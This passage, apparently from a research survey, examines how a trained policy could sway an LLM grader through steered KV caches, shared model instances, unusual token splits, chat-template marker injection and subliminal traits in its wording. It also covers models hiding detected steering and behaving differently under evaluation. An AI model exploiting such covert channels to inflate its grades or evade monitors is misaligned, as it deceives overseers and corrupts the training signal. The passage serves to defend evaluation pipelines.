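The paper on Claude that the document quoted was an earlier version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey made vectors for 50 random words and added them to Claude's activations from just before the question until the end of the reply. A trial succeeded only if Claude reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials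 without an injection, none of the production models reported an injected thought. Because the vector was still being added while Claude answered, these results show the effect of live steering rather than of a cache.

A later experiment in the same paper does concern earlier states. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in Claude's reply with a random word, such as "bread". When the user asked in the next turn whether Claude had meant to say the word, Claude normally said it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the conversation with the vector for "bread" added on the tokens of the sentence, before the filled-in reply. Claude called the word an accident less often, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it.

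The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer disowned the word. In one control, Lindsey injected the vector for a different random word, to check that an injection alone wasn't enough. In another, Lindsey applied the matching vector to the tokens of the later question, which had no similar effect. The vector worked best slightly past the middle of Opus 4.1's layers, whereas the detection experiment worked best about two-thirds of the way through. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect.

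In Lindsey's experiment, Claude's activations before a word appeared partly determined whether it accepted the word as its own. A similar comparison between work and earlier activations might contribute to the leniency models show when they grade work in the conversation that produced it, but Lindsey didn't ask Claude for ratings.

### Would a grader notice?

If models could reliably detect an injected steering vector, a developer could ask the grader whether anything had altered its state. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's detection experiment on two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9 percent of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7 percent. But when Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" about three-quarters of the time. When the steering stopped at the end of the prompt, Qwen's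 detection rate hardly changed, but it mentioned the right concept much less often at later injection layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but can't identify it, and that steering can have lasting effects that the model doesn't recognise.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether the models detect interventions on their activations at all. They added trials in which they left the activations alone and instead used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts. Even when given a separate option for manipulation through the prompt, they failed to distinguish it from injection. Singh and colleagues argue that a general sensitivity to irregularity explains the results. They also found that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported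 an injection, whereas it did well in the experiments by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues whenever the prompt included any kind of document.

The steered cache changed the answer whether or not this is introspection, so the question makes little difference to the leak. But the objections do make a grader's own report a poor safeguard, and a denial is also weak evidence that nothing was injected. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced detection in Gemma 3 27B to features that respond to an injection and suppress other features that produce a default "no". When they removed the direction in the model's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. The unmodified model had therefore been denying many injections it could detect.

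### Three routes for steering leakage

*Steering leakage* is an effect of steering that persists after the intervention ends or reaches a step it was not meant to affect. If a developer steers a policy during a safety test and then has the same model grade the results, the steering can affect the score in three ways.

| Route | What carries the influence | Does encoding the plain text again in an unsteered session stop it? |
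|---|---|---|
| Reused cache | Keys and values computed under steering | Yes |
| Shared model instance | The vector, which the server still adds during grading | Yes |
| Output text | Words the policy chose under steering | No |

Serving programs can reuse a cache across conversations. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) notes that vLLM and SGLang share cached keys and values between prompts that begin with the same text. If such a program looked up caches by their text alone, an unsteered grading session could receive keys and values from a steered session that began with the same text. This risk follows from the design, not from a reported incident.

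Reusing a model's KV cache has changed the verdicts of LLM judges even without steering. In *When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B write four candidate answers to each question and then judge them together. In one condition, the judge encoded all the text afresh. In another, it used a cache assembled from the states the model had computed while writing the candidates. The candidate texts were identical in both conditions.

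When each candidate built on the ones before it, the judge picked the same candidate in only 31.4 percent of cases on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Random choice would give about 25 percent. Agreement was higher on school mathematics (50.9 percent) and programming (64.6 percent), but it fell to between 19.9 and 27.5 percent on all three tests when the experimenters shuffled the candidates. The problem often did not show in the accuracy of the judge's final answer. On MMLU, accuracy rose from 45.1 to 49.0 percent, although on the mathematics questions it fell from 71.3 to 11.8 percent.

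The main cause seems to be that the reused states contained no comparison between the candidates in the judge's prompt. When Liang and colleagues re-encoded everything but prevented each candidate from attending to the ones before it, agreement on MMLU fell to 22–32 percent. The experiment shows that a verdict can depend on cached states, but not that the writers' states biased it toward any particular candidate.

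If the grader shares a model instance with the policy, steering applied to the policy can affect the grader even when the grader starts with an empty cache. Steering usually runs as an addition to the model on the server, and starting a new conversation doesn't switch it off. An active vector can also change replies on unrelated topics. In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, Jumle (2026) stored the shift in activations caused by a statement such as "I can't stand jazz" and added it back in later conversations when the topic matched. With this topic restriction, about 98 percent of replies to unrelated prompts were word for word the same as without the vector. When Jumle removed the restriction, only 5.7 percent stayed the same in one model and 10.1 percent in the other.

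A vector that changes a model's reply may not change its verdict, and a fixed vector can carry only certain kinds of information. The models correctly used a stored fact, such as the name of the user's dog, in at most 15 percent of replies, compared with 96 to 98 percent when the fact was in the text. They used broad preferences somewhat more reliably, but only at moderate steering strength. Steering that remains active during grading is therefore more likely to make the grader harsher or more lenient overall than to give it specific information about the artifact. The direction of the effect can be hard to predict. Depending on what Jumle subtracted when making the vector, a stored dislike of jazz could lead the model to recommend jazz.

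Encoding the text again stops both of these routes. Let *F*(*X*, *A*) be the internal state that an unsteered model computes from the task *X* and the artifact *A*. A grader that starts from this state receives only *A* from the policy, so steering can affect the score only by changing *A*. A grader that starts from a cache computed under a vector *v* has a different state, *F*ᵥ(*X*, *A*), so the score can change while *A* stays the same, which breaks the first separation condition.

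To keep steering from affecting a later grading step, the server must recompute the keys and values, or at least reuse only those from unsteered sessions, and the grading request must go to an instance without the vector. Opening a new conversation doesn't guarantee either condition.

The output text can still carry the effects of steering to the grader, because the grader has to read it. A policy steered towards cats may mention cats in an unrelated report, and the grader's new session will encode those words. If they sway the grader without bearing on the task, they violate the second separation condition. They may also carry a trait that only a closely related model picks up.

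### Models trained to detect steering

Some evaluations use steering to make a model less able to tell a test from real use, in the hope that it will behave more naturally. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that one such vector reduced Llama-3.1-8B's ability to distinguish the two. But if the model can detect the steering, the steering may itself be a sign of a test.

Rivera and Africa (2025) showed in *Steering Awareness* that models can learn to detect steering. They fine-tuned seven open models on examples with and without injected concepts, then tested them on 121 concepts absent from the training data. Qwen 2.5 32B detected 95.5 percent of the injections, compared with 7.9 percent before training, and named the concept in 71.2 percent of cases. None of the models reported an injection when there was none.

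In Gemma 2 9B, detection worked well for vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as those used in training, but fell to 1 percent for vectors made by a different statistical method, principal component analysis. The training also reduced the model's accuracy on school mathematics from 82.8 to 13.0 percent. A weaker version of the same change kept detection intact and raised mathematics accuracy to 33.2 percent.

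Training the models to detect steering did not help them resist it. Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, and each gave the intended wrong answer more often after the detection training, by 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points. One reason is that the original models tended to produce nonsense under strong steering, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

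A result from a steered evaluation therefore needs an extra check, because a model that detects the steering might behave well for that reason alone. The experiments don't show that any deployed model does this. Steering may also be less effective than a simple instruction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) measured how often a model produced a marker in response to signs of evaluation. Telling the model in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the rate close to zero, and steering vectors reduced it less.

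### Could a policy do this without an experimenter?

In all of the steering experiments, someone with access to the model's internals chose a vector and added it. A policy in training lacks that access and can influence its own activations only through the text it produces and, over many updates, through its weights.

Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests that a model has some control over what it represents while it writes. Lindsey told Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The models represented the word more strongly than when told *not* to think about it, and promising a reward for thinking about it had a similar effect. In Opus 4.1, the representation faded by the last layer, so it had essentially no effect on the text. The keys and values from the middle layers could still have carried it into a later turn, but Lindsey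 didn't test whether it affected any later judgment.

No published study appears to show a trained policy changing a real grade through a cache. The judges in the cache-reuse experiment gave real verdicts, but no policy had learned to influence them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested something closer to one model writing a cache that another reads. They had a fine-tuned, broadly misaligned version of Qwen compute the cache for the first turn, then had the original model answer the questions. The probability of "yes" rose by an average of 11.9 points on debatable questions, such as whether social media is bad for mental health, but by only 0.8 points on questions about detecting the change. They describe the experiment as exploratory, and the fine-tuned model had not been trained to influence the answers.

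## Does the grader read the same tokens the policy wrote?

A grader that encodes the policy's text from scratch gets neither the policy's cache nor its choice of tokens. The policy may have written "Hello" as one token or as "Hel" followed by "lo", and the text is the same either way. The choice matters for grading if the grader receives the policy's tokens, and for training if the trainer receives only the text.

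### One text, many token sequences

A *tokenizer* converts text into tokens and back. Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters or bytes and joins neighbouring pieces using a fixed list of merge rules. The same text therefore always produces the same sequence, called its *canonical tokenization*. But the shorter pieces stay in the vocabulary, so other sequences decode to the same text. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that even "Hello, world" has hundreds of these sequences, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the text.

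Encoding text with τ and then decoding it with κ always returns the original text, so κ(τ(*text*)) = *text*. Decoding a token sequence *z* and then re-encoding it can produce a different sequence, and *z* is canonical only if τ(κ(*z*)) = *z*. In GPT-2's vocabulary, for instance, decoding and re-encoding the three tokens "tha", "n" and "ks" produces the single token "thanks".

A model trained only on canonical sequences still gives the others some probability, because the softmax function that produces its next-token probabilities never outputs exactly zero. The probability of a text is the sum over all the sequences that decode to it:

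*p*(*text*) = Σ *p*(*z*), over every *z* with κ(*z*) = *text*

The canonical sequence usually accounts for nearly all of this sum, according to *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024).

Decoding a model's answer and encoding it again rarely changes the tokens. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, tested this on 2,048 answers sampled from each of four open models in three settings. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on school mathematics, up to 5.2 percent of answers came back with different tokens. In every other setting the share was at most 0.39 percent, and the differing tokens never exceeded 0.08 percent of the total.

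### How much the splits could carry

If the policy can split each word of a 100-word artifact into tokens in two ways, the same text has 2¹⁰⁰ possible token sequences. A grader that reads token IDs (the numbers that identify tokens) could therefore receive up to 100 bits from the splits alone, more than enough to encode a mark from 0 to 10, which takes fewer than 4. A grader that reads the decoded text receives none of those 100 bits.

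The full 100 bits would require the policy to use both splits of every word equally often. If it uses the unusual split with probability *p*, independently for each word, the capacity per word is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.01 this is about 0.08 bits, or 8 bits for the whole artifact.

Converting tokens to text loses the boundaries between them, which is a nuisance in steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking content. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a sender who generates the tokens "no" and "body" but transmits the text "nobody". The receiver can't tell whether the sender chose the token "no" or the token "nobody". The same loss protects a grader from messages hidden in the token boundaries, but not from messages hidden in the wording.

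A pipeline is exposed if it passes token IDs, or a cache computed from them, to the grader. For example, a training program might send the sampled sequence to a reward model with the same tokenizer, or an LLM judge might continue from the stored tokens of the policy's conversation. Test suites that run on files are not exposed, nor are graders that receive only text.

### How models respond to unusual splits

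Token splits can affect a score only if the grader responds to them. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three chat models prompts from 20 benchmarks, with the text split into tokens at random. Qwen2.5-7B kept 93.4 percent of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7 percent and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1 percent. Performance fell more when the models had to pick an answer immediately than when they could write freely, which may matter for judges that reply with only a score.

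Unusual token splits sometimes improve a model's accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B chose the right description of a piece of code 82.9 percent of the time when it read the prompt character by character, and 68.6 percent of the time when it read canonical tokens. A judge might therefore understand the same program better or worse depending on how it is tokenized. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) finds that this sensitivity also varies by language.

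Training reduces a model's sensitivity to how text is split into tokens, but doesn't remove it. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) compared OLMo-2-7B's internal states for different splits of the same prompt. As pretraining went on, the differences shrank in the earlier layers but grew in the last one. The finished chat model solved some programming tasks only when the prompt was split in an unusual way.

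Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, measured the effect of a single split. They took 20 sentences and split one token at a time, at all 526 positions the vocabulary allowed. Each time, they measured how well the base version of OLMo-2-7B predicted a fixed continuation *y*\*:

*f*(*z*) = −log π(*y*\* | text before, *z*, text after)

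Here *z* is the token sequence of the altered passage, and π is the probability the model assigns. *f* is measured in nats, which are units based on natural logarithms, and a higher value means the model finds the continuation less likely. The median split raised *f* by 0.11 nats, which cuts the continuation's probability by about 10 percent. The most harmful split raised it by 4.02 nats, which divides the probability by about 56, but 39.2 percent of splits made the continuation *more* likely.

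If the continuation were a judge's "pass" verdict with a probability of 60 percent, the median split would lower that probability to about 54 percent and the most harmful split would lower it to about 1 percent. This is only an illustration, because Wolf and colleagues measured ordinary continuations in a model without chat training.

They also split up to 20 tokens in succession, in 50 random orders for each of 16 sentences. On average, *f* rose with the number of splits in every sentence, but at very different rates. Differences between sentences explained 43 percent of the variance, a rise common to all sentences 36 percent, and the choice of splits 21 percent. A judge that barely reacts to splits in one artifact may therefore react strongly in another.

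Wolf and colleagues made models respond more consistently by fine-tuning them to respond to retokenized prompts as the original model had responded to canonical ones. They prove that this leaves the lowest achievable loss unchanged, because the split of a prompt contains no information about the right continuation. Randomly splitting the text that the model has to *predict* raises the lowest achievable loss by the entropy of the splits, and teaches the model to write unusual splits itself. One model trained that way produced non-canonical tokens at a rate of 0.42, compared with less than 0.001 when only the prompts had unusual splits. Some splits also bypass a model's safety training. The consistency training made this much rarer, but lowered benchmark accuracy somewhat.

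### When the trainer encodes the text again

Decoding protects the grader but can cause problems in training. Reinforcement learning changes the probability of the tokens the policy sampled, but if the training program stores only the text and encodes it again, it may change the probability of other tokens. *No More Retokenization Drift*, a vLLM blog post by the team behind the training framework Agent Lightning, calls this *retokenization drift*. In its example, a model writes "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING", and the trainer's tokenizer splits it into "HAV" and "ING".

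A simpler example comes from LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), a post about the training framework Miles. The policy writes "Hel" and "lo", and the tokenizer encodes the resulting text as the single token "Hello". Let *x* be the preceding context and *A* the advantage, which is the attempt's score relative to others in its group. The update should follow the gradient of

*A* · [log π("Hel" | *x*) + log π("lo" | *x*, "Hel")]

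but the trainer uses the gradient of

*A* · log π("Hello" | *x*)

For example, if the policy gives "Hel" a probability of 0.01, "lo" after it 0.9, and "Hello" 0.6, the bracket in the first expression is log 0.009 ≈ −4.7, while the log-probability in the second expression is log 0.6 ≈ −0.5. If *A* is positive, the trainer makes "Hello" more likely, although the policy never produced that token. Since the probabilities of the next token must sum to 1, this tends to make "Hel" less likely, even though "Hel" was part of the successful attempt.

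Trainers often correct for small mismatches by comparing the probabilities that two programs assign to each token. Agent Lightning points out that this correction fails here because the mismatch isn't at the level of individual tokens.

Dong and Qin measured how far a change of tokens alone moves an update. From one checkpoint of Qwen2.5-0.5B, they computed an update on eight answers to addition problems, then computed it again after splitting some of the tokens in two. The text, rewards and advantages stayed the same. For comparison, they computed an update on a different batch of answers:

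*R* = (mean distance caused by splitting) / (mean distance caused by changing the batch)

They divided each distance by the average length of the two updates being compared. Splitting about one token in 25 moved the update more than half as far as a new batch did (*R* = 0.556). Splitting a third of the tokens raised *R* to 0.945. Splitting the earliest possible token in each answer moved the update 1.65 times as far as splitting the latest. The changes also pointed partly in the same direction across batches from one checkpoint, so they could add up over training.

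In a simplified case that Dong and Qin analysed, no reweighting of the update can remove the effect. The policy writes two-letter strings using only "a" and "b", and it has sampled "ab". If each string is one token, the update changes the probabilities of all four strings, including the ratio of "ba" to "bb". If each letter is a token, the update doesn't change the probabilities of the letters that follow "b", so this ratio stays fixed. Unless "ba" and "bb" are equally likely, the two updates agree only when both are zero. The proof treats the two tokenizations as separate tables of probabilities, so it doesn't directly apply to a neural network.

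Real pipelines produce much less drift than these experiments. Dong and Qin split at least 3 percent of tokens, while re-encoding real answers changed at most 0.08 percent. Re-encoding also mostly merged tokens, whereas the experiments split them.

The effect on accuracy is uncertain. In 14 of 18 pairs of training runs on school mathematics, the run with the original tokens was more accurate than the run with a tenth of them split. The average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.2 to 3.8. In the planned analysis, which excluded two pairs, the lead was 2.9 points with an interval above zero, but Dong and Qin note that the exclusion rule favoured the original tokens. Changing only the order of the training data produced differences with a standard deviation of 9.9 points.

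### Token IDs for the trainer, text for the grader

*Token-in/token-out* systems avoid drift by keeping the sampled token IDs throughout. In LMSYS's definition, everything the model read and wrote up to the end of one turn must be an exact prefix of what it reads in the next. *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that works this way. It sends token IDs to the model and receives token IDs and their log-probabilities back. The model's earlier replies keep their original IDs, and the system encodes only new messages, such as tool results.

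Training with ProRL Agent raised Qwen3-14B's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software issues, from 15.4 to 23.6 percent. Zhang and colleagues removed several components one at a time to measure what each contributed, but they did not do this for token-in/token-out, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

A system can keep token IDs for the trainer without giving them to the grader. For programming tasks, ProRL Agent takes the final solution from a file and runs hidden tests on it. The file contains only text, so how the policy split that text into tokens can't affect the test results. The trainer still uses the tokens that the policy sampled.

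Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) recommends a single rule, "never re-encode tokens you've decoded", but many agents replace old turns with a summary when a conversation gets too long. The next reply follows a history that the model never produced. *Agentic RL* suggests treating everything up to the last such edit as a prompt and training only on what comes after. This can leave a few hundred tokens to train on out of tens of thousands.

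### Where the artifact meets the grading prompt

A grader that receives text still has to split it into tokens, and the split can depend on the text around the artifact. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer can encode two line breaks as one token at the end of a text but as two when more text follows. The first and last characters of an artifact can likewise merge into tokens with adjacent characters from the grading prompt.

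Such merges seem rare. Dong and Qin examined 1,301 worked math solutions that alternate written reasoning with calculator results. Encoding each solution as a whole, instead of piece by piece, changed the tokens at only 19 of 8,564 boundaries. Each time, an equals sign had merged with the decimal point or minus sign after it. Even so, a fixed-artifact comparison should put the same characters around the artifact in both conditions, or encode the artifact separately.

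*Chat templates* can cause larger changes. A template turns a list of messages into one string and marks where each message begins and ends and who wrote it. If the policy calls a tool, the software may convert the call into structured data and later write it out again with different spacing. In Dong and Qin's constructed test cases, none of nine tool calls kept its exact text. The Agent Lightning team warns that the conversion may also repair a faulty call. A grader that reads the repaired version would credit the policy with something it didn't write.

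Templates can also delete text. LMSYS explains that the default templates for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 remove any reasoning from before the last user message. When a developer asks for a rating in a new user message, the judge's input includes the reasoning behind the work if the software continues from the stored tokens, but not if it applies the template again. Two developers could therefore ask the same question in the same conversation and get ratings based on different information.

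The markers create a security problem because some tokenizers convert ordinary text that spells out a marker into the marker's special token. In three Llama answers in Dong and Qin's audit, the model had spelled out a marker in ordinary tokens, and re-encoding turned it into the special token.

If the tokenizer turns a string in the artifact into a message marker, the judge may treat part of the artifact as a separate message. Developers generally assume that they alone decide where the artifact ends and the instructions begin, and this breaks that assumption. The developer can prevent it by encoding the artifact separately with special-token recognition turned off. Plain-language instructions and short strings that win high marks can still influence the judge.

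Continuing from the stored tokens has a similar weakness. GLM-4.7 ends its turn by producing the marker that opens the next message, which may be the marker for the wrong kind of sender. Miles replaces such a marker before adding the next message, and excludes the replacement from training. Without this step, the policy's choice of marker could affect who the judge thinks sent the grading request.

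### Could a policy learn to use token splits?

A policy might learn to raise its score through token splits, but no published study appears to show this. The policy would have to produce unusual splits often enough for training to act on them, the grader would have to receive the token IDs and score some splits higher than others, and the trainer would have to use the original IDs. If the trainer encoded the text again, it would reinforce the canonical tokens, and the policy could not learn the splits from its reward. Token-in/token-out keeps the original IDs and so removes this accidental barrier, which is another reason to give the grader only text.

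The low rates in Dong and Qin's audit suggest that most models would rarely come across a useful split by chance. The rate of 0.42 in one of Wolf and colleagues' models shows that a model can learn to produce unusual splits, but that model learned from examples containing them, not from a reward.

Developers who must pass token IDs to a grader can decode each artifact, encode it again and record how often the tokens change. A rising rate during training would be a warning sign. They can also run a fixed-artifact comparison by grading both token sequences and comparing the scores.

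Another option is to stop the policy from producing unusual splits. Vieira and colleagues do this by blocking any next token that would make the sequence non-canonical. This slightly improved the models' predictions of ordinary text in most of their tests, because the models no longer assigned probability to sequences that never occur in training data. Their fast check for canonical tokens is occasionally wrong, so a few unusual splits may still get through.

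## Can an output carry a signal that only a related model picks up?

A grader that receives plain text still sees the policy's exact wording, which may contain patterns that mean nothing to a person but affect a model similar to the policy.

*Steganography* is the deliberate hiding of a message in innocent-looking content for a receiver that has a way to find it. A *statistical trace* can arise unintentionally. When a model picks "random" numbers, for example, its choices have slight regularities, which can reflect a trait that the text never mentions. *Shared taste* requires no hidden content. Two models with similar training may both favor short paragraphs and numbered lists, and each will then tend to give the other's work high marks.

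A clean context does not stop any of these, because each is in the artifact itself and so breaks the second separation condition. To find them, a developer has to give the same artifact to a different grader, not just start a new session with the same one.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *subliminal learning*, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from output unrelated to that trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They told a teacher that it loved owls and had it write number sequences. After fine-tuning on these sequences, a student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model, even though the researchers had filtered out references to the trait. Misaligned teachers passed on misalignment in the same way.

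Gisler and colleagues found the effect in ordinary prose. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects. An LLM judge discarded paraphrases that strayed from the original meaning. A second copy of the model then trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. It chose dolphins 19.1 points more often, and eagles 11.1 points more often, than a copy trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The effects for wolves and elephants were below 3 points, and the one for owls was not statistically significant. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points.

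In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced most of the effect to a single steering vector. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, and had teacher models write number sequences. For each trait, they made a vector from the average change that the teacher's prompt caused in the teacher's activations.

They also found that fine-tuning had shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. When they removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared, even though the prompt still told the teacher to love the animal. Steering a teacher without that prompt also passed on the trait. In the student, undoing the shift along the learned direction removed more than half of the trait's effect, so one vector doesn't explain the whole effect.

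Blank and colleagues propose that a steering vector has several effects at once. A vector for owls makes the model mention owls, but it also shifts the model's choice of digits in meaningless ways. Filtering removes the mentions of owls but leaves the digits. As the student learns to predict those digits, its activations move along the same vector, so it also becomes fond of owls. If this is right, a trait should transfer only when its vector can produce the trait directly. Across 16 animals, they found a correlation of 0.75 between the vector's direct effect on the preference and the preference's transfer. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on Qwen's stated preferences, and none of those preferences transferred.

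In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) biased the teacher with a vector instead of a prompt. They trained the vector to make a model produce a chosen word or phrase, then added it to the model's activations while the model wrote lists of three-digit numbers. They fine-tuned an unsteered copy of the model on 10,000 of these lists. The experiment covered four open models, nine animals and eight phrases such as "AI is superior to humans". Prompting the teacher meaningfully changed the students' animal preferences in only one of the four models, whereas steering it had a clear effect in all four. Steering also made the students more likely to produce the phrases, though the probability remained low.

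The number lists can hold a precise record of the vector. Morgulis and Hewitt froze the original model and trained one new vector to reproduce the lists. They compared the new vector with the original vector by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and near 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.97 for "AI is superior to humans" in Qwen2.5-7B, but only 0.16 for a phrase about the end of the world. The method is not a general detector of hidden traits, since it failed in preliminary tests when the teacher's bias came from a prompt.

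The two papers differ on what training subliminal learning requires. Blank and colleagues found it only with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and with optimisers such as Adam, which scale each weight's update separately. Morgulis and Hewitt also found it with full fine-tuning, and with plain gradient descent after searching for suitable settings. Their steered teachers produced a stronger signal, which may explain the difference.

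### Why a shared base model matters

If a vector's effect on digits has no meaning, an unrelated model has no reason to connect those digits with owls. Blank and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. They made vectors for ten animals and emotions in each model, and had both models write text under each trait. They then steered each model with its own vector and measured whether this helped it predict the text:

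relative improvement = (*L* − *L*_steered) / *L*

where *L* is the model's average loss per token. Steering reliably helped each model predict its own text. OLMo's vectors made its predictions of Qwen's numbers *worse*, and didn't help with Qwen's ordinary prose either. Two versions of OLMo-3-7B, by contrast, could use their vectors on each other's text.

*Subliminal Learning Across Models* (Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, 2025) describes exceptions in which normal-looking text transferred positive sentiment about subjects such as Catholicism and New York City between model families. Gisler and colleagues point out that the filtered text was still associated with those subjects, so an unrelated model could have learned from the text's meaning.

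A second exception is harder to explain that way. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that selects, from existing answer pairs, those where a particular instruction most strengthens the teacher's preference for the better-rated answer. The selected pairs look unrelated to the instruction, but training on them produces the instructed behaviour, even in models unrelated to the teacher.

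### How much judges favour their relatives

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a judge's scores directly. Preference leakage occurs when a judge gives inflated scores to a model whose training data came from a model related to the judge. The paper distinguishes three relationships between the generator and the judge: they are the same model, one was trained from the other or on its output, or both belong to one family.

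They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the resulting students against one another on two sets of open-ended questions. Let *W*(*i*, *j*) be the win rate that judge *j* gives to the student of model *i*. The student's inflation is

[*W*(*i*, *i*) − *M*] / *M*, where *M* = [*W*(*i*, *i*) + *W*(*i*, *j*)] / 2

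and the preference leakage score averages this over the two students in a pair. If each judge gave its own student 62 percent of the wins, for instance, the score would be 24 percent.

The next table compares the relationships, using Mistral students and judges from the GPT and Gemini families.

| Relationship between data generator and judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
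| Generator trained on the judge's output | 19.3% with the same prompts, 22.3% with new ones |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

Leakage did not occur in every case. Between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the leakage scores were −0.1 percent for Mistral students and 1.7 percent for Qwen students. Leakage was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and it grew with the share of synthetic text in the training data.

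The judges didn't need to recognise their students. When asked to identify them, the judges were right between 30 and 53 percent of the time, no better than guessing. But a small classifier could tell the three groups of students apart by their answers with 82.4 percent accuracy, so the answers contained distinctive features.

Judges can also favour a related model without this kind of training. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 pairwise judgments from four open families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No judge rated its own answers. For each family *f*, they compared the support *P* that its answers received from the related judge with the average support from the other three:

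lift(*f*) = *P*(*f*, *f*) − ⅓ Σ *P*(*j*, *f*), over the other judges *j*

The answers are the same in both terms, so their quality cancels. The lift ranged from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Comparing how one judge treats different families is a more obvious method, but it would have been badly misleading. It gave Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi almost none, largely because Qwen's answers were better.

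Familiar wording may explain much of the judges' preference for answers from their own family. Judges gave the tokens in those answers about twice the probability of tokens in other answers. Adjusting for this reduced the statistical effect of family by 61 percent, though Awuni and colleagues don't claim that familiarity causes the preference. The order of the answers was a larger problem, since swapping them changed the winner in 55.4 percent of pairs. The experimenters averaged over both orders to remove this effect.

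Some judges do not favour related models. A check in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent advantage for a judge's own family. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) compared models that generate text in two different ways, and found that two of six judges marked down answers from models that generate text the same way they do.

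A judge's bias towards its own model family distorts comparisons between developers' models more clearly than it distorts training, because a bonus that every attempt receives equally cancels out in GRPO. A related judge might still prefer the attempt with the most familiar wording, but Awuni and colleagues trained no models, so their results don't show how much the bonus varies between attempts.

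### Traits that pass from the judge to the policy

Two experiments from 2026 show hidden signals in a judge's decisions and illustrate how a score can depend on irrelevant details of an artifact. Both experiments concern what the policy learns from the judge, so they don't show a policy influencing its own grade.

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had Qwen2.5-7B write five number sequences for each prompt, and used a second copy as the judge. They marked a sequence as preferred if its probability under the judge rose the most when they told the judge to love a certain animal. The student received one bit from each label, indicating which of two sequences was better.

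They trained one student on these labels and another on the same labels reversed. The first gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the second did on 96 percent of test questions for lions, 82 percent for cats and 52 percent for pandas. When the prompted judge instead had to name the sequence it preferred, the figures fell to 12, 0 and 34 percent, so the effect disappeared or reversed. A judge fine-tuned to love the animal gave mixed results. Ordinary LLM judges also answer in text, so the first figures probably overstate the risk with them.

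*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether a judge's preference can pass to a student through GRPO. The students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was the student's own base model with a preference for one animal, and it scored each list by the probability it assigned to that list. In 17 of 46 settings, the student's preference moved significantly towards the judge's animal, compared with a student whose judge preferred another animal. The shifts were small, and the largest changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 18 percent.

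The signal lay in surface details. For example, the judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their favourite animal's name. To a first approximation, the effect of one update is

Δ ≈ *η* Σ *d*(*c*) *k*(*c*), over the student's attempts *c*

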